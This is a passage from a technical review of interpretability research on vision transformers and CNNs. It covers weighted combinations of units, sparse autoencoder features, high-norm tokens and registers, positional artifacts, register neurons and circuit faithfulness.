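The 2023 study did not test weighted combinations of units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran the same task on both single units and weighted combinations, but only in CNNs. For each of 80 channels per network, they found the 300 images that activated it most and factorised the layer's activations on those images into ten directions with no negative weights. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

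In a second experiment, they tried to block the shortcut by choosing weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones or from related categories.

| Network and version of the task | Single channels | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

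Combinations scored higher than single channels in every comparison, and on ResNet-50 the gap grew from about 5 points to 9 once the shortcut was harder to use. The first row also replicates the 2023 result for single channels reasonably well (78.8% against 83.0%). However, the comparison may favor combinations, because each was the most dominant of ten candidates, while the single channels were not selected for coherence.

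The advantage of combinations was larger in deeper layers, whereas Kim and colleagues found a dip in the middle for transformers. The automated scores for single units follow a third pattern, starting high, falling in the first fifth of the network, climbing steadily and dropping again near the end. Differences in networks, units and displays could all contribute to these discrepancies, so the dip shouldn't be treated as a general property of middle layers.

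In an exploratory test, however, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference in the automated score between a layer's original units and the features of two kinds of SAE. The score compares whole images, so if SAE features respond to small regions, as Kim and colleagues found in early layers, it would miss much of their coherence. This might reconcile the two results, but nobody seems to have tested it.

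### A coherent unit can still have a poor map

An SAE feature that responds only to the eyes of fish would probably get a "yes" from every rater, even though its map would miss most of the fish. A high rating is evidence that the brightest places in a map have something in common. It doesn't measure how much of the fish the map misses, and it provides little evidence about what else activates the feature weakly.

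The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues comes closer to testing location. It used SAE features from the last layer of six vision transformers. Participants saw a feature's top images with heat maps, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph. The score depends on the percentile of the clicked spot in the new photograph's heat map. A spot with the map's mean value scores 50, and the brightest spot scores 100. If the mean lies at the 70th percentile and the click at the 91st, the score is

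$$50 + 50\times\frac{0.91 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 85.$$

The median was 86 for a supervised ViT-B, about 80 for CLIP and 71 for DINOv2. Participants who described features in words were most confident about DINOv2's features (3.68 out of 5), although their descriptions of these features agreed least with each other. People's confidence that they understand a feature is evidently a poor guide to whether they do, which is also a problem for yes-or-no ratings.

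Even in this task, each click tests only one point, so a click on a fish's eye can earn full marks whether the feature covers the whole fish or only the eye. The heat maps came from RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and records how the feature changes. They therefore show which pixels the feature depends on, not its values at the patch tokens. The study did not include single units. Adding residual channels to the same task would give the closest human counterpart to Kuroki and Yamasaki's comparison.

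*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test that uses more of the activation map. A language model reads captions of image patches along with a feature's activations, and guesses what the feature responds to. A language model then uses that guess to predict the activation at every patch of ten other images, five of which are random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so missed regions and false alarms both lower it. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method in a user study. They also found that the usual measures of SAE quality, such as sparsity and how close the directions are to right angles, did not correlate with this score or with one another, so a sparse dictionary may still contain many features that people can't make sense of.

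Ratings do not show whether the network uses what a feature represents. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that coherent top images may not establish any causal influence on a vision model's behaviour. In their CNN study, Colin and colleagues checked how sensitive the class score was to each direction by multiplying the direction's activation by the gradient. Combinations mattered about as much as single channels in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG16. This makes the comparison fairer, but a gradient only estimates the effect of a change, which an intervention would measure directly.

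### Distributed coding is not yet superposition

If weighted combinations look more coherent than single units, the patterns people recognise are probably spread over several units. Superposition would produce this result, but so would a plain rotation. In the earlier two-channel example, where "fish" and "water" are at right angles, raters would find both channels confusing and both combinations clear.

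*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components were more interpretable than single neurons in AlexNet. Principal components are orthogonal and never outnumber the channels, so they can't represent superposition. Combinations of units can therefore be more interpretable than single units even when there are no more features than channels.

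Colin and colleagues use a different argument for superposition in their CNN study. They measured how concentrated each combination was on a few channels, from 0 (spread evenly) to 1 (a single channel), and found an average of 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16. They take ResNet-50's lower average as a sign of more superposition. But directions at right angles to each other would also score lower if they were rotated away from the individual channels. The ten directions for each channel's image set could easily all be at right angles, because the layers have at least 64 channels.

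The SAEs of Kim and colleagues have more features than channels, with over 3,000 in some layers against 768, but the number of features was chosen before training. To support superposition, more than 768 of a layer's features would have to be both meaningful and distinct. A random sample of 200 could estimate the share that people find meaningful, but not how many are distinct, because an SAE can split one concept into several near-duplicates. For example, raters could find five features for slightly different fish fins meaningful, even though together the five occupy little more than one dimension.

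## Comparisons of differently trained models: where noise in patch features comes from

A map can be noisy even if its unit responds to only one concept, because the noise may come from the patch tokens. If the token for a patch of empty sky contains information about the fish, even a perfect "fish" unit will be active on that patch. Researchers have looked for the source of such errors mainly by changing how they train or build a vision transformer and comparing the resulting patch tokens.

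### High-norm tokens and registers

LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, works well with DINO but poorly with its successor DINOv2, whose features are otherwise strong. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to a small group of high-norm tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens have a norm below 100 at the output of the last layer, but 2.37% have a norm above 150. DINO has no such group. The high-norm tokens become distinct around layer 15 of 40. They appear only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of the six model sizes.

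These tokens usually fall on background patches that closely resemble their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what the tokens contain.

| What the probe predicts from one token | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Its position (exact patch) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The pixels of its patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class of the image | 65.8% | 69.0% |
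| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The gap is small for ImageNet classes but very large for aircraft and cars. A classifier given one high-norm token, often from empty background, identifies the aircraft almost as well as one given the CLS token (87.3%). Darcet and colleagues infer that large models learn to recognise patches that contain little information and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

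Their remedy is to give the model other places to store it. A register is an extra learned token that is included in every attention block, doesn't correspond to any patch, and is discarded at the end. Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, DeiT-III (a supervised classifier) and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) with and without four registers. With registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three models, and in DINOv2 the registers had high norms instead. In a smaller test with a single register, aircraft could be identified from that register about as accurately (71.1%) as from high-norm patch tokens in the model without one (73.3%).

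Training DINOv2 with registers raised the share of PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs in which LOST found an object from 35.3% to 55.4%. The share rose from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III but fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Linear segmentation of everyday scenes improved by only 0.1 to 1.3 points of mean IoU.

Adding registers hardly changed the ordinary tokens. A probe identified their positions correctly 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with them, and pixel reconstruction was equally good. Registers therefore fix a few very bad cells of a map but should leave the noise spread over all the other cells.

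### Five claims on other models

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, checked five of these claims on a wider range of pretrained models, including Swin and PVT, two transformers that merge patches in stages. For the probes, they classed the 2% of each model's tokens with the largest norms as high-norm.

| Claim | Where it held | Exceptions and limits |
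|---|---|---|
| Artifacts are high-norm tokens | DINOv2-giant | DINOv2-large has peaks in its attention maps without matching long tokens |
| Large models develop high-norm tokens | The largest DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models | Small DeiT-III and base OpenCLIP models have them too |
| High-norm tokens lie on redundant patches | DINOv2-giant, DeiT-III-medium, OpenCLIP-base | The pattern is reversed in DINOv2-small, weak in Swin and absent in PVT |
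| They hold little local and much global information | DINOv2-giant; mostly DeiT-III-medium and OpenCLIP-base | Position results are mixed, and Swin and PVT behave differently |
| Registers remove artifacts without lowering accuracy | DINOv2 | No other model tested |

The exception to the first claim may depend on which block is measured. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* reports that token lengths drop sharply in the final block of DINOv2-large, and that one block earlier a group of background tokens has an average length of 523, compared with 54 for other background tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured after the final block, where much of this difference may have disappeared.

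The second claim, that high-norm tokens appear only in large models, originally applied just to the DINOv2 family. Darcet and colleagues also found these tokens in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so a ViT-B/16 like the one in the CE-FAM tests can have them too.

For the fourth claim, the evidence on global information is fairly consistent. High-norm tokens predicted the ImageNet class more accurately than ordinary ones in DINOv2-giant (68% against 50%), OpenCLIP-base (69% against 59%) and DeiT-III-medium (79% against 69%), but they were much worse for reconstructing pixels. The position test shows little outside DINOv2, because even ordinary tokens in OpenCLIP-base and DeiT-III-medium predicted the correct patch less than 8% of the time. In PVT, high-norm tokens predicted their own position perfectly, which would happen if the token with the highest norm were always in the same place.

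Registers raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points at every size. The small and base models, which had no high-norm tokens to remove, gained about as much as the others, so the gain isn't evidence that such tokens do harm.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, found that sparse autoencoder features of the longest tokens mostly represent texture and background, which seems to contradict the global account. But they used layer 8 of DINOv2-small and took the longest 2.37% of its tokens. In a model without a separate group of long tokens, this cut-off picks the longest ordinary ones, so the result is weak evidence about the tokens that Darcet and colleagues described.

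### Artifacts that remain when the norms are normal

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a symptom. They define the patch score of a patch as the cosine similarity between its token and the CLS token:

$$S(p) = \frac{z(p)\cdot z_{\text{CLS}}}{\lVert z(p)\rVert\,\lVert z_{\text{CLS}}\rVert}.$$

Their point-in-box measure is the share of single-object images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box around the object. For CNNs, the average of all positions replaces the CLS token.

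| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | With registers | With their fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 55.1 |
| Images and texts (CLIP type) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 50.1 |
| No labels (DINO) | 71.1 | 44.5 | not tested | 69.7 |

Registers removed the high norms, but the point-in-box score was slightly lower. DINO, which never had high norms, also scores poorly. This is good evidence that a model's background tokens can resemble the whole image even when their norms are normal.

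The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how large the boxes are, because a randomly chosen patch would land in a box covering half the image half the time. If the boxes are about that size, as the annotated regions in Su and Luo's ImageNet test seem to be, then 42.7 is worse than chance. A low score also doesn't mean that the object is hard to find, because a token can represent "fish" clearly along one direction without resembling the CLS token overall. DINO has one of the low scores, yet LOST finds objects in 61.9% of VOC 2007 images with it.

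Shi, Yu and Yang attribute the artifacts to a shortcut they call lazy aggregation. Image-level labels don't specify where the object is, and attention lets any token receive information from any other. Since most patches are background, the easiest way to form a good CLS token may be to spread information about the object over background tokens and collect it from there.

They tested this on a supervised ViT-B/16 by hiding patches of the input. Accuracy didn't fall when they hid the 70% of patches with the highest scores, but it fell by up to 60 points when they hid the 70% with the lowest scores. The highest-scoring patches therefore contain few pixels that matter for the class, and their tokens must resemble the CLS token because of information from elsewhere in the image.

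Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-S raised point-in-box from 50.1 to 59.8 but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Larger patches, which reduce the share of background tokens, also raised point-in-box (from 44 to 52) and lowered accuracy (from 62% to 55%). The training curves suggest that lower accuracy does not in itself raise point-in-box, since the score stayed between about 42 and 44 while accuracy rose.

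Their fix, LaSt-ViT, computes each channel of the CLS token by averaging only the K patches whose values in that channel are most stable under a smoothing filter. With this change, the high norms also disappeared. When a CLIP ViT-B/16 labelled each patch by its similarity to class names, mean IoU rose from 49.0% to 75.0% on a VOC benchmark and from 3.1% to 8.3% on ADE20K, a harder set of scenes.

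An ablation on OpenCLIP helps to separate the possible reasons.

| How the model forms the image vector | Mean IoU on VOC |
|---|---|
| Attention | 10.7 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 13.5 |
| Maximum over patches, per channel | 71.9 |
| LaSt-ViT, K = 98 | 75.9 |

Averaging all patches hardly helps, even though it trains the final patch tokens directly, which an ordinary CLS model doesn't do. Most of the improvement comes from letting each channel ignore many patches, as expected under the shortcut account. The smoothing filter adds only four points over a plain maximum, perhaps because it runs across neighbouring residual channels, whose order is arbitrary. However, a network trained with the filter could adapt to it.

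Other results also distinguish noise in patch features from high norms. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found no noticeable high-norm patch tokens in transformers that generate images, but registers still made their feature maps smoother. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, started from a DINOv2-type model that already had a remedy for high norms. Giving the CLS token and the patch tokens separate normalisation weights raised the model's average segmentation score from 64.5 to 65.6, and also separating some of the attention weights brought gains of up to 2.2 points.

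### Clean attention maps and the last layer

Registers make attention maps look better, but the maps may then describe less of what the model does. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied DINOv2 with registers at four sizes. In the last layer, attention adds two sums to the CLS token:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}} a_i v_i \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}} a_j v_j.$$

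An attention map shows only the weights a_i in the patch sum. Lappe and Giese removed one sum at a time and used centred kernel alignment to compare the remaining output with the full one. In the small and base models, the patch sum alone gave almost the same arrangement of images as the full output. The two arrangements no longer matched closely in the large and giant models, and in the giant model the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches did.

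They give an example in which the giant model's attention map looks clean, yet the patch sum has a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output. The two vectors are almost at right angles, so we could learn almost nothing about the output from a neat bright region over a fish.

Removing the registers doesn't restore the link in the giant model, because the CLS token already has nearly its final value before the last layer and the skip connection passes it on. Information from the patches must still have reached the CLS token or the registers in earlier layers, so these results limit what one can infer from last-layer attention but don't show that local content is unimportant. The problem affects concept maps less because they are computed directly from each patch token.

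### Position vectors as a source of noise

In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) attribute the noise in patch features to the position vectors that the model adds to its tokens at the input. When they gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, so that patches differed only in their position vectors, the output had much the same grid-like pattern as it did for real photographs. A DINOv2 model trained without position vectors lacked the pattern. In a video, the pattern stayed roughly fixed in the frame while the content changed.

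They therefore write a patch token as

$$z(p) \approx f(x,p) + g(p) + h(x,p),$$

where f is the content of image x at p, g is a pattern that depends only on position, and h is whatever depends on both. To separate the terms, they feed the model many crops and flips of one image. The fish moves around the grid from crop to crop, but g stays in place. Since this is slow, they then train a single transformer block to predict the cleaned tokens, using 10,000 images.

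This block improved object discovery with LOST on VOC 2007 from 30.8% to 58.0% for DINOv2-base, and from 38.0% to 56.1% for the version with registers. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in DINOv2-base, so something else must have caused LOST's poor results with that model.

The evidence that position vectors are the main cause of the noise is weaker than the evidence that the method works. Every patch in an image of zeros is equally redundant, so anything that singles out some patches must depend on their position. The model without position vectors produces clean maps, but this may have a drawback. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) found that removing position vectors makes tokens at different places nearly interchangeable. Part of the method's improvement also comes from combining many views of an image. In one segmentation test, combining views without modelling the artifacts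 raised mean IoU from 65.4% to 67.8%, and the full decomposition raised it to 70.9%.

Classifiers also use position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) edited 20 positional SAE features in an early block of a supervised ViT-B. Replacing their values with those from the patch at the same position in another image left accuracy at 80.8%, but swapping values between patches of one image reduced it to 56.0%. Removing the positional pattern from the finished map is therefore safer than removing it from the tokens while the model is still computing.

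### Registers for models that already exist

Retraining a large model just to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead add 16 registers to a copy of a trained model and use the original as the teacher. The teacher processes ten versions of each image, most shifted by whole patches and some flipped. Chen and colleagues move the resulting tokens back to where their content lies in the original image and average them. They then train the copy to produce these averaged tokens from the unaltered image in one pass, updating only the registers, the position vectors, the patch embedding and the last attention layer.

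Unlike Yang and colleagues' method, this doesn't assume that the artifact has the same form in every view. The difference matters when the two methods are compared by linear segmentation on VOC 2012, in mean IoU:

| Model | Original | Yang and colleagues' denoiser | Self-distilled registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 84.9 |
| CLIP (value vectors) | 70.3 | 71.4 | 75.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 71.3 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
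| DFN-CLIP | 72.0 | 70.5 | 73.0 |

The denoiser does best on DINOv2 and makes two of the CLIP-type models worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that artifacts keep a fixed pattern in DINOv2 but not in CLIP. This fits Yang and colleagues' own measurements of how strongly the features depend on position, which were 0.44 for DINOv2 and 0.11 for CLIP on a scale where 0 means no dependence.

Chen and colleagues also found that retraining the position vectors helped less as they added registers, and they take this as a sign that position alone doesn't explain the artifacts. But unfreezing the last attention layer significantly improved the match with the teacher, so this result isn't clear evidence for registers either.

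Averaging over shifts does not remove artifacts that move with the image content. If the model always stores global information in the same piece of sky, for example, Chen and colleagues' procedure would line up the resulting artifacts from all ten versions and preserve them.

### Which explanations can be true together

The accounts differ most on token length. Darcet and colleagues use it to define the problem, whereas Shi, Yu and Yang treat it as a late symptom. Chen and colleagues found that artifacts were shorter than the surrounding tokens in CLIP and OpenCLIP, but longer in DINOv2 and DFN-CLIP. Their OpenCLIP result conflicts with those of Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues, who saw long tokens in that model, perhaps because the studies used different checkpoints. Because artifacts can be short, a filter that deletes only the longest tokens will miss some of them.

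The shortcut account and the storage account are easier to reconcile. Background tokens could resemble the CLS token from the start of training, and some could grow long only later, in models that rely heavily on them. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* describes a plausible mechanism. In DINOv2-large, the background tokens that later receive the most attention from the CLS token first draw heavily on the CLS token, around blocks 13 to 15. Their lengths rise sharply from about block 17, and the CLS token begins to concentrate its attention on them around blocks 18 to 20.

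Order alone doesn't establish a cause, so the study also capped the attention that patches could give the CLS token. With that attention set to zero, the average length of these tokens fell by 76%, from 523 to 124, while other background tokens shortened by only 8%. Attention to the CLS token is evidently a major cause, but it can't be the only one, because the shortened tokens were still more than twice as long as ordinary background tokens. The experiment also doesn't explain why training produced this behavior. Image-level labels and abundant background could have encouraged it.

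A patch's position could determine whether it holds global information. In the original DINOv2, high-norm tokens fell in vertical stripes across the grid. Darcet and colleagues linked the stripes to the way DINOv2's training code resized the position vectors. Adding smoothing to the resizing removed the stripes, but the high-norm tokens remained. This fits a combined account in which the model stores information from the whole image only in plain patches, and position influences which plain patches it uses. This account may hold for DINOv2 but not for CLIP.

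Shifting a photograph by a few patches could test whether an artifact depends on position or image content. If the artifact stays in the same grid cell, it depends on position. If it moves with the part of the image it was on, it depends on content. If it appears somewhere else, it probably depends on both.

### What shared artifacts do to a fused map

Artifacts in patch tokens often affect many channels at the same patch. In *ElasticDino*, Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues (2026) measured this in nearly uniform regions of ImageNet photographs, where features should barely change. They computed how steeply each channel varies from place to place and correlated the steepness between channels. For DINOv2, the average correlation between channels was 0.29, compared with 0.11 between the channels and the image. For DINOv3, the figures were 0.30 and 0.12. The shared pattern therefore remains in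 DINOv3 even though the model uses rotary position encoding, ostensibly to keep position from leaking into the features (*What DINO saw*, 2026).

A noise correlation of 0.3 limits the gain from plain averaging to a factor of about 1.8, according to the earlier formula. The measured correlation is not quite the one in the formula, because it ignores whether a channel goes up or down. Some of the artifact may cancel by chance when the signs differ.

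To see what a long token does, suppose that an artifact adds c(p)a to the token at p, where a is a direction of length one. The fused map then contains the error

$$(w\cdot a)\,c(p).$$

In DINOv2-large, tokens have 1,024 channels. If the weights w have length one and a direction unrelated to an artifact token of length 523, that token will typically score about 523/√1,024, or 16, positive or negative. An ordinary fish token of length 57 whose cosine similarity with w is 0.3 scores 17. An artifact in the sky can therefore look about as bright as the fish in a map of the scores, even though it is unrelated to fish. Dividing each token by its length would reduce the artifact's score to about 0.03 and the fish token's to 0.3.

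Opposing weights can do better if the artifact has a stable direction. Replacing w with

$$w' = w - (w\cdot a)\,a$$

makes the error zero at every patch, because some channels now subtract what others add. If w is the concept's own direction and has cosine similarity c with a, this costs only a share c² of the concept's signal. A stable direction is plausible for high-norm tokens. Lappe and Giese found that the longest register in DINOv2-giant had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, owing to extreme values in a few channels. The remaining channels could still differ from image to image, and normalisation before the attention block shrinks the extreme ones. OpenCLIP may even have learned such weights itself. Darcet and colleagues saw artifacts in its queries and keys but not in its values, as if the value matrix cancelled them.

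One can remove a fixed positional pattern by subtracting the average map over many images. This also removes some real signal if photographers usually put the fish in the middle.

Neither correction works if the token in the sky contains "fish" in the same direction as the tokens on the fish. Then a and the concept vector coincide, c is 1, and subtracting the artifact also removes "fish" from the tokens on the fish. The leak has to be prevented where it arises, for example by training with a different way of forming the CLS token or by limiting how much information patches take from it. Moving high-norm activations into extra tokens after training can help with the long vectors.

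CE-FAM's translator receives only channel averages, so its training does little to encourage opposing weights. A single token ten times as long as the rest shifts an average over 196 patches by about 5% of an ordinary token's length. If that token also contains global information about the fish, it helps the translator match CLIP's score, so training may favour weights that make the sky bright.

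## Interventions inside the model: what causes noise and what the maps reveal

Comparing trained models can show that registers remove high-norm tokens, but it can't identify the part of the network that produces them. To find that part, researchers intervene on a trained model by changing selected activations, running the remaining layers as usual and recording the effect. Interventions can also test whether combinations of units carry more of a model's computation than single units do, and whether a model relies on the concept that a map displays.

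### A few neurons that create high-norm tokens

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) measured the maximum norm of the patch tokens after every attention and MLP block of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, on 1,000 ImageNet images. The maximum norm jumped after the MLP block of layer 6, and the CLS token's attention then began to concentrate on a few patches. In that MLP block, fewer than ten hidden neurons had consistently high activations at the token with the largest norm. Their activation maps were bright at all the high-norm patches of an image and almost nowhere else.

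Jiang and colleagues call these units register neurons and find them with a simple search. For each image x, they list the set O_x of patches whose tokens exceed a threshold length, which is 75 for OpenCLIP. They then score every MLP neuron n by its average activation at those patches over M images:

$$s_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_x \frac{1}{|O_x|}\sum_{p\,\in\,O_x} A_n(x,p).$$

The search covers the layers leading up to the jump and returns the neurons with the highest scores, 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2-large. In DINOv2-large, the jump comes after the MLP block of layer 17.

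A high score only shows that a neuron is active where the long tokens are. To test whether the neurons cause the long tokens, Jiang and colleagues chose a patch p* and replaced each register neuron's activation map with

$$A'_n(p) = \begin{cases}\max_q A_n(q) & \text{if } p = p^*,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The high norm and the CLS token's attention both moved to p*, and the other patch tokens had ordinary norms. With several patches chosen, the high-norm tokens could form the shape of a heart.

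Jiang and colleagues found little effect when they did the same with randomly chosen neurons, even when they gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations. High activations are therefore not enough by themselves. What each neuron writes into the token also matters, and the register neurons they examined write large values into the same few residual channels.

This is strong evidence that the register neurons determine where high-norm tokens form. It doesn't explain why these neurons respond to plain background, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that attention layers and position vectors may also contribute. Register neurons can also mislead labelling methods such as CLIP-Dissect, which would give each one a word even though its main role seems unrelated to any concept.

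### Why deleting the neurons hurts the model

The same edit can move the high norms out of the image patches. Jiang and colleagues add an extra token, made of zeros, and copy the register neurons' highest activations to it. They call it a test-time register because it needs no training. In DINOv2-large, a linear classifier that received only this token identified the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, the same as with a high-norm patch token. Accuracy was 73.3% with a token from the centre of the image and 85.6% with the CLS token. The added token started with no information about the image, so it must have gathered that information through attention.

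Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere also removes the high-norm tokens, but it lowers OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. A likely reason is that a head's attention weights must sum to one. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a high-norm token and a total of 0.4 to all the others. If the first weight drops to zero, the others must grow by a factor of 2.5, so the head adds 2.5 times as much of their content to the residual stream.

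Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by keeping the register neurons at zero and giving every attention head one extra key and value, which they averaged from the test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens appeared.

The extra key and value are the same for every photograph, so they can't contain information about any particular one. OpenCLIP can evidently classify ImageNet photographs without image-specific information from its high-norm tokens, which makes it less likely that it uses them mainly as a memory. DINOv2 could be different. Darcet and colleagues found that probes can read such information from its high-norm tokens, so the same experiment on DINOv2 would be a better test of the memory account.

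CLIP often mislabels an object if someone writes the name of a different object on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, the success rate of this attack fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the writing with a plain colour lowered it to 7.6%. So when a patch becomes a high-norm token, most of its content no longer affects the model's output. If this happened to a patch on a fish, a map for "fish" would probably have a hole there.

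### What removing high-norm tokens gains

Jiang and colleagues compared last-layer attention maps with masks of the main object in ImageNet photographs. They also used LOST to find objects in VOC 2007.

| Model | IoU of attention map (%) | Pixel accuracy (%) | Objects found by LOST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 | 32.2 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 | 56.2 |
| DINOv2, test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 | 53.8 |
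| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 | 30.9 |

In DINOv2, a test-time register provides most of the improvement in object discovery that trained registers do. It is also cleaner evidence that high-norm tokens made LOST fail, because it changes a single model. The DINOv2 models with and without trained registers come from separate training runs, which could differ in other ways.

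Jiang and colleagues report the best object discovery result among the keys, queries and values of the last four layers. Removing the high-norm tokens barely improves this result for OpenCLIP, probably because its values already contain little background noise.

The IoU scores are harder to interpret. DINOv2 with trained registers has a lower IoU than the original but a higher pixel accuracy, which could happen if its maps mark too little of each object. The scores also can't be the usual average of the object and background IoUs, because that average is never less than half the pixel accuracy, and four of the five scores are lower than that. So they are not comparable with the 59.0% that Gandelsman and colleagues reported for 200 CLIP neurons.

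Linear segmentation of everyday scenes improved from 48.2% to 49.1% for DINOv2 and from 40.2% to 40.3% for OpenCLIP. These gains are about as small as those from trained registers.

None of these tests used concept maps. A researcher could compute single-channel and fused maps on the same model, with and without a test-time register, and score both kinds of map against masks. If the register improved the single-channel maps much more than the fused ones, high-norm tokens would explain part of fusion's advantage. The researcher would first have to check whether the supervised ViT-B/16 from the CE-FAM experiments has high-norm tokens.

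### Circuits of channels and circuits of SAE features

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for most of a particular behaviour. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim and colleagues built circuits from single neurons and from SAE features and compared how well each kind reproduced the model's output. The neurons are presumably residual channels, as they were in the paper's human ratings.

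They first estimate how much unit u in one layer affects the output through unit d in the next:

$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u_0).$$

Here m is the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes, and u₀ is the median activation of u. For example, if u is 2 above its median, and each increase of 1 in u raises d by 0.5, and each increase of 1 in d raises m by 3, then the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The method selects the k most important units in the last layer, then the k units in the previous layer that matter most to those already selected, and so on back to the first layer.

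Faithfulness measures how much of the output the circuit C preserves when everything outside it stays at its median:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where G is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. If m is 9 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 7 for the chosen circuit, faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%. Kim and colleagues averaged this over circuits of different sizes, using 1,500 ImageNet images.

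| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The selected features do far better than the selected neurons in all three models. In CLIP, the selected neurons are only slightly better than random ones.

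Part of the gap between neurons and features could come from the search for circuits. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and correcting for this noise in the supervised model raised faithfulness from 26.3% to 61.4% for neurons and from 74.2% to 94.1% for features. A better search might find more faithful circuits of neurons, but the gap in CLIP seems too large for this to close.

Kim and colleagues also measured completeness, the faithfulness of what remains after removing the circuit, so lower is better. Removing the selected features from the supervised model destroyed 99.6% of the output, and removing the selected neurons destroyed 94.2%. But removing random neurons destroyed 81.0%, so this measure separates good circuits from bad ones much less clearly.

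Faithfulness here measures compactness, because a circuit with all 768 residual channels in every layer would leave the model unchanged and score 100%. The comparison therefore shows that a few SAE features preserve more of the output than a few channels do. The rotation argument predicts this even without superposition. Using principal components as the units would help to distinguish rotation from superposition as the explanation.

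SAE features also have built-in advantages. Most of them are inactive on any one image, so leaving them out changes little. A feature circuit can also include an error term, a single node that contains everything the SAE did not reconstruct. Kim and colleagues also average each unit over all tokens, so the result concerns which units matter and is not evidence that their maps are accurate.

Their debiasing experiment tests individual features more directly. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the classifier had learned to associate the two. Kim and colleagues looked at the circuit for one freight-car image, found a feature for graffiti and removed it. They did the same for six other classes with similar problems, and measured how well the class score separated images of the real object from images with only the misleading feature. The average AUC rose from 0.854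 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for a method that analyses the whole training set for each class. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848.

The classifier therefore relied on what these features represent. Nobody removed the best single channel for graffiti as a comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that a combination was necessary.

### Adding a concept to a blank image

Researchers can remove a feature to test whether a model relies on it, or add one to test whether it is enough to produce an effect. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) added concept directions inside SigLIP, the image encoder of a vision-language model, while the model processed a plain grey image. In up to 43% of trials, the model's answer described the concept as visible in the picture. Adding random directions never had this effect.

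A weighted combination of units can thus be enough to make the model's output mention something that isn't in the image. This is good evidence that the direction represents the concept in a form the later layers can use, and isn't just a pattern that a probe happened to find. It doesn't show that a real photograph of the concept affects the output through the same direction. Most trials also failed, even at the best setting.

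### Circuits from single neurons in CNNs

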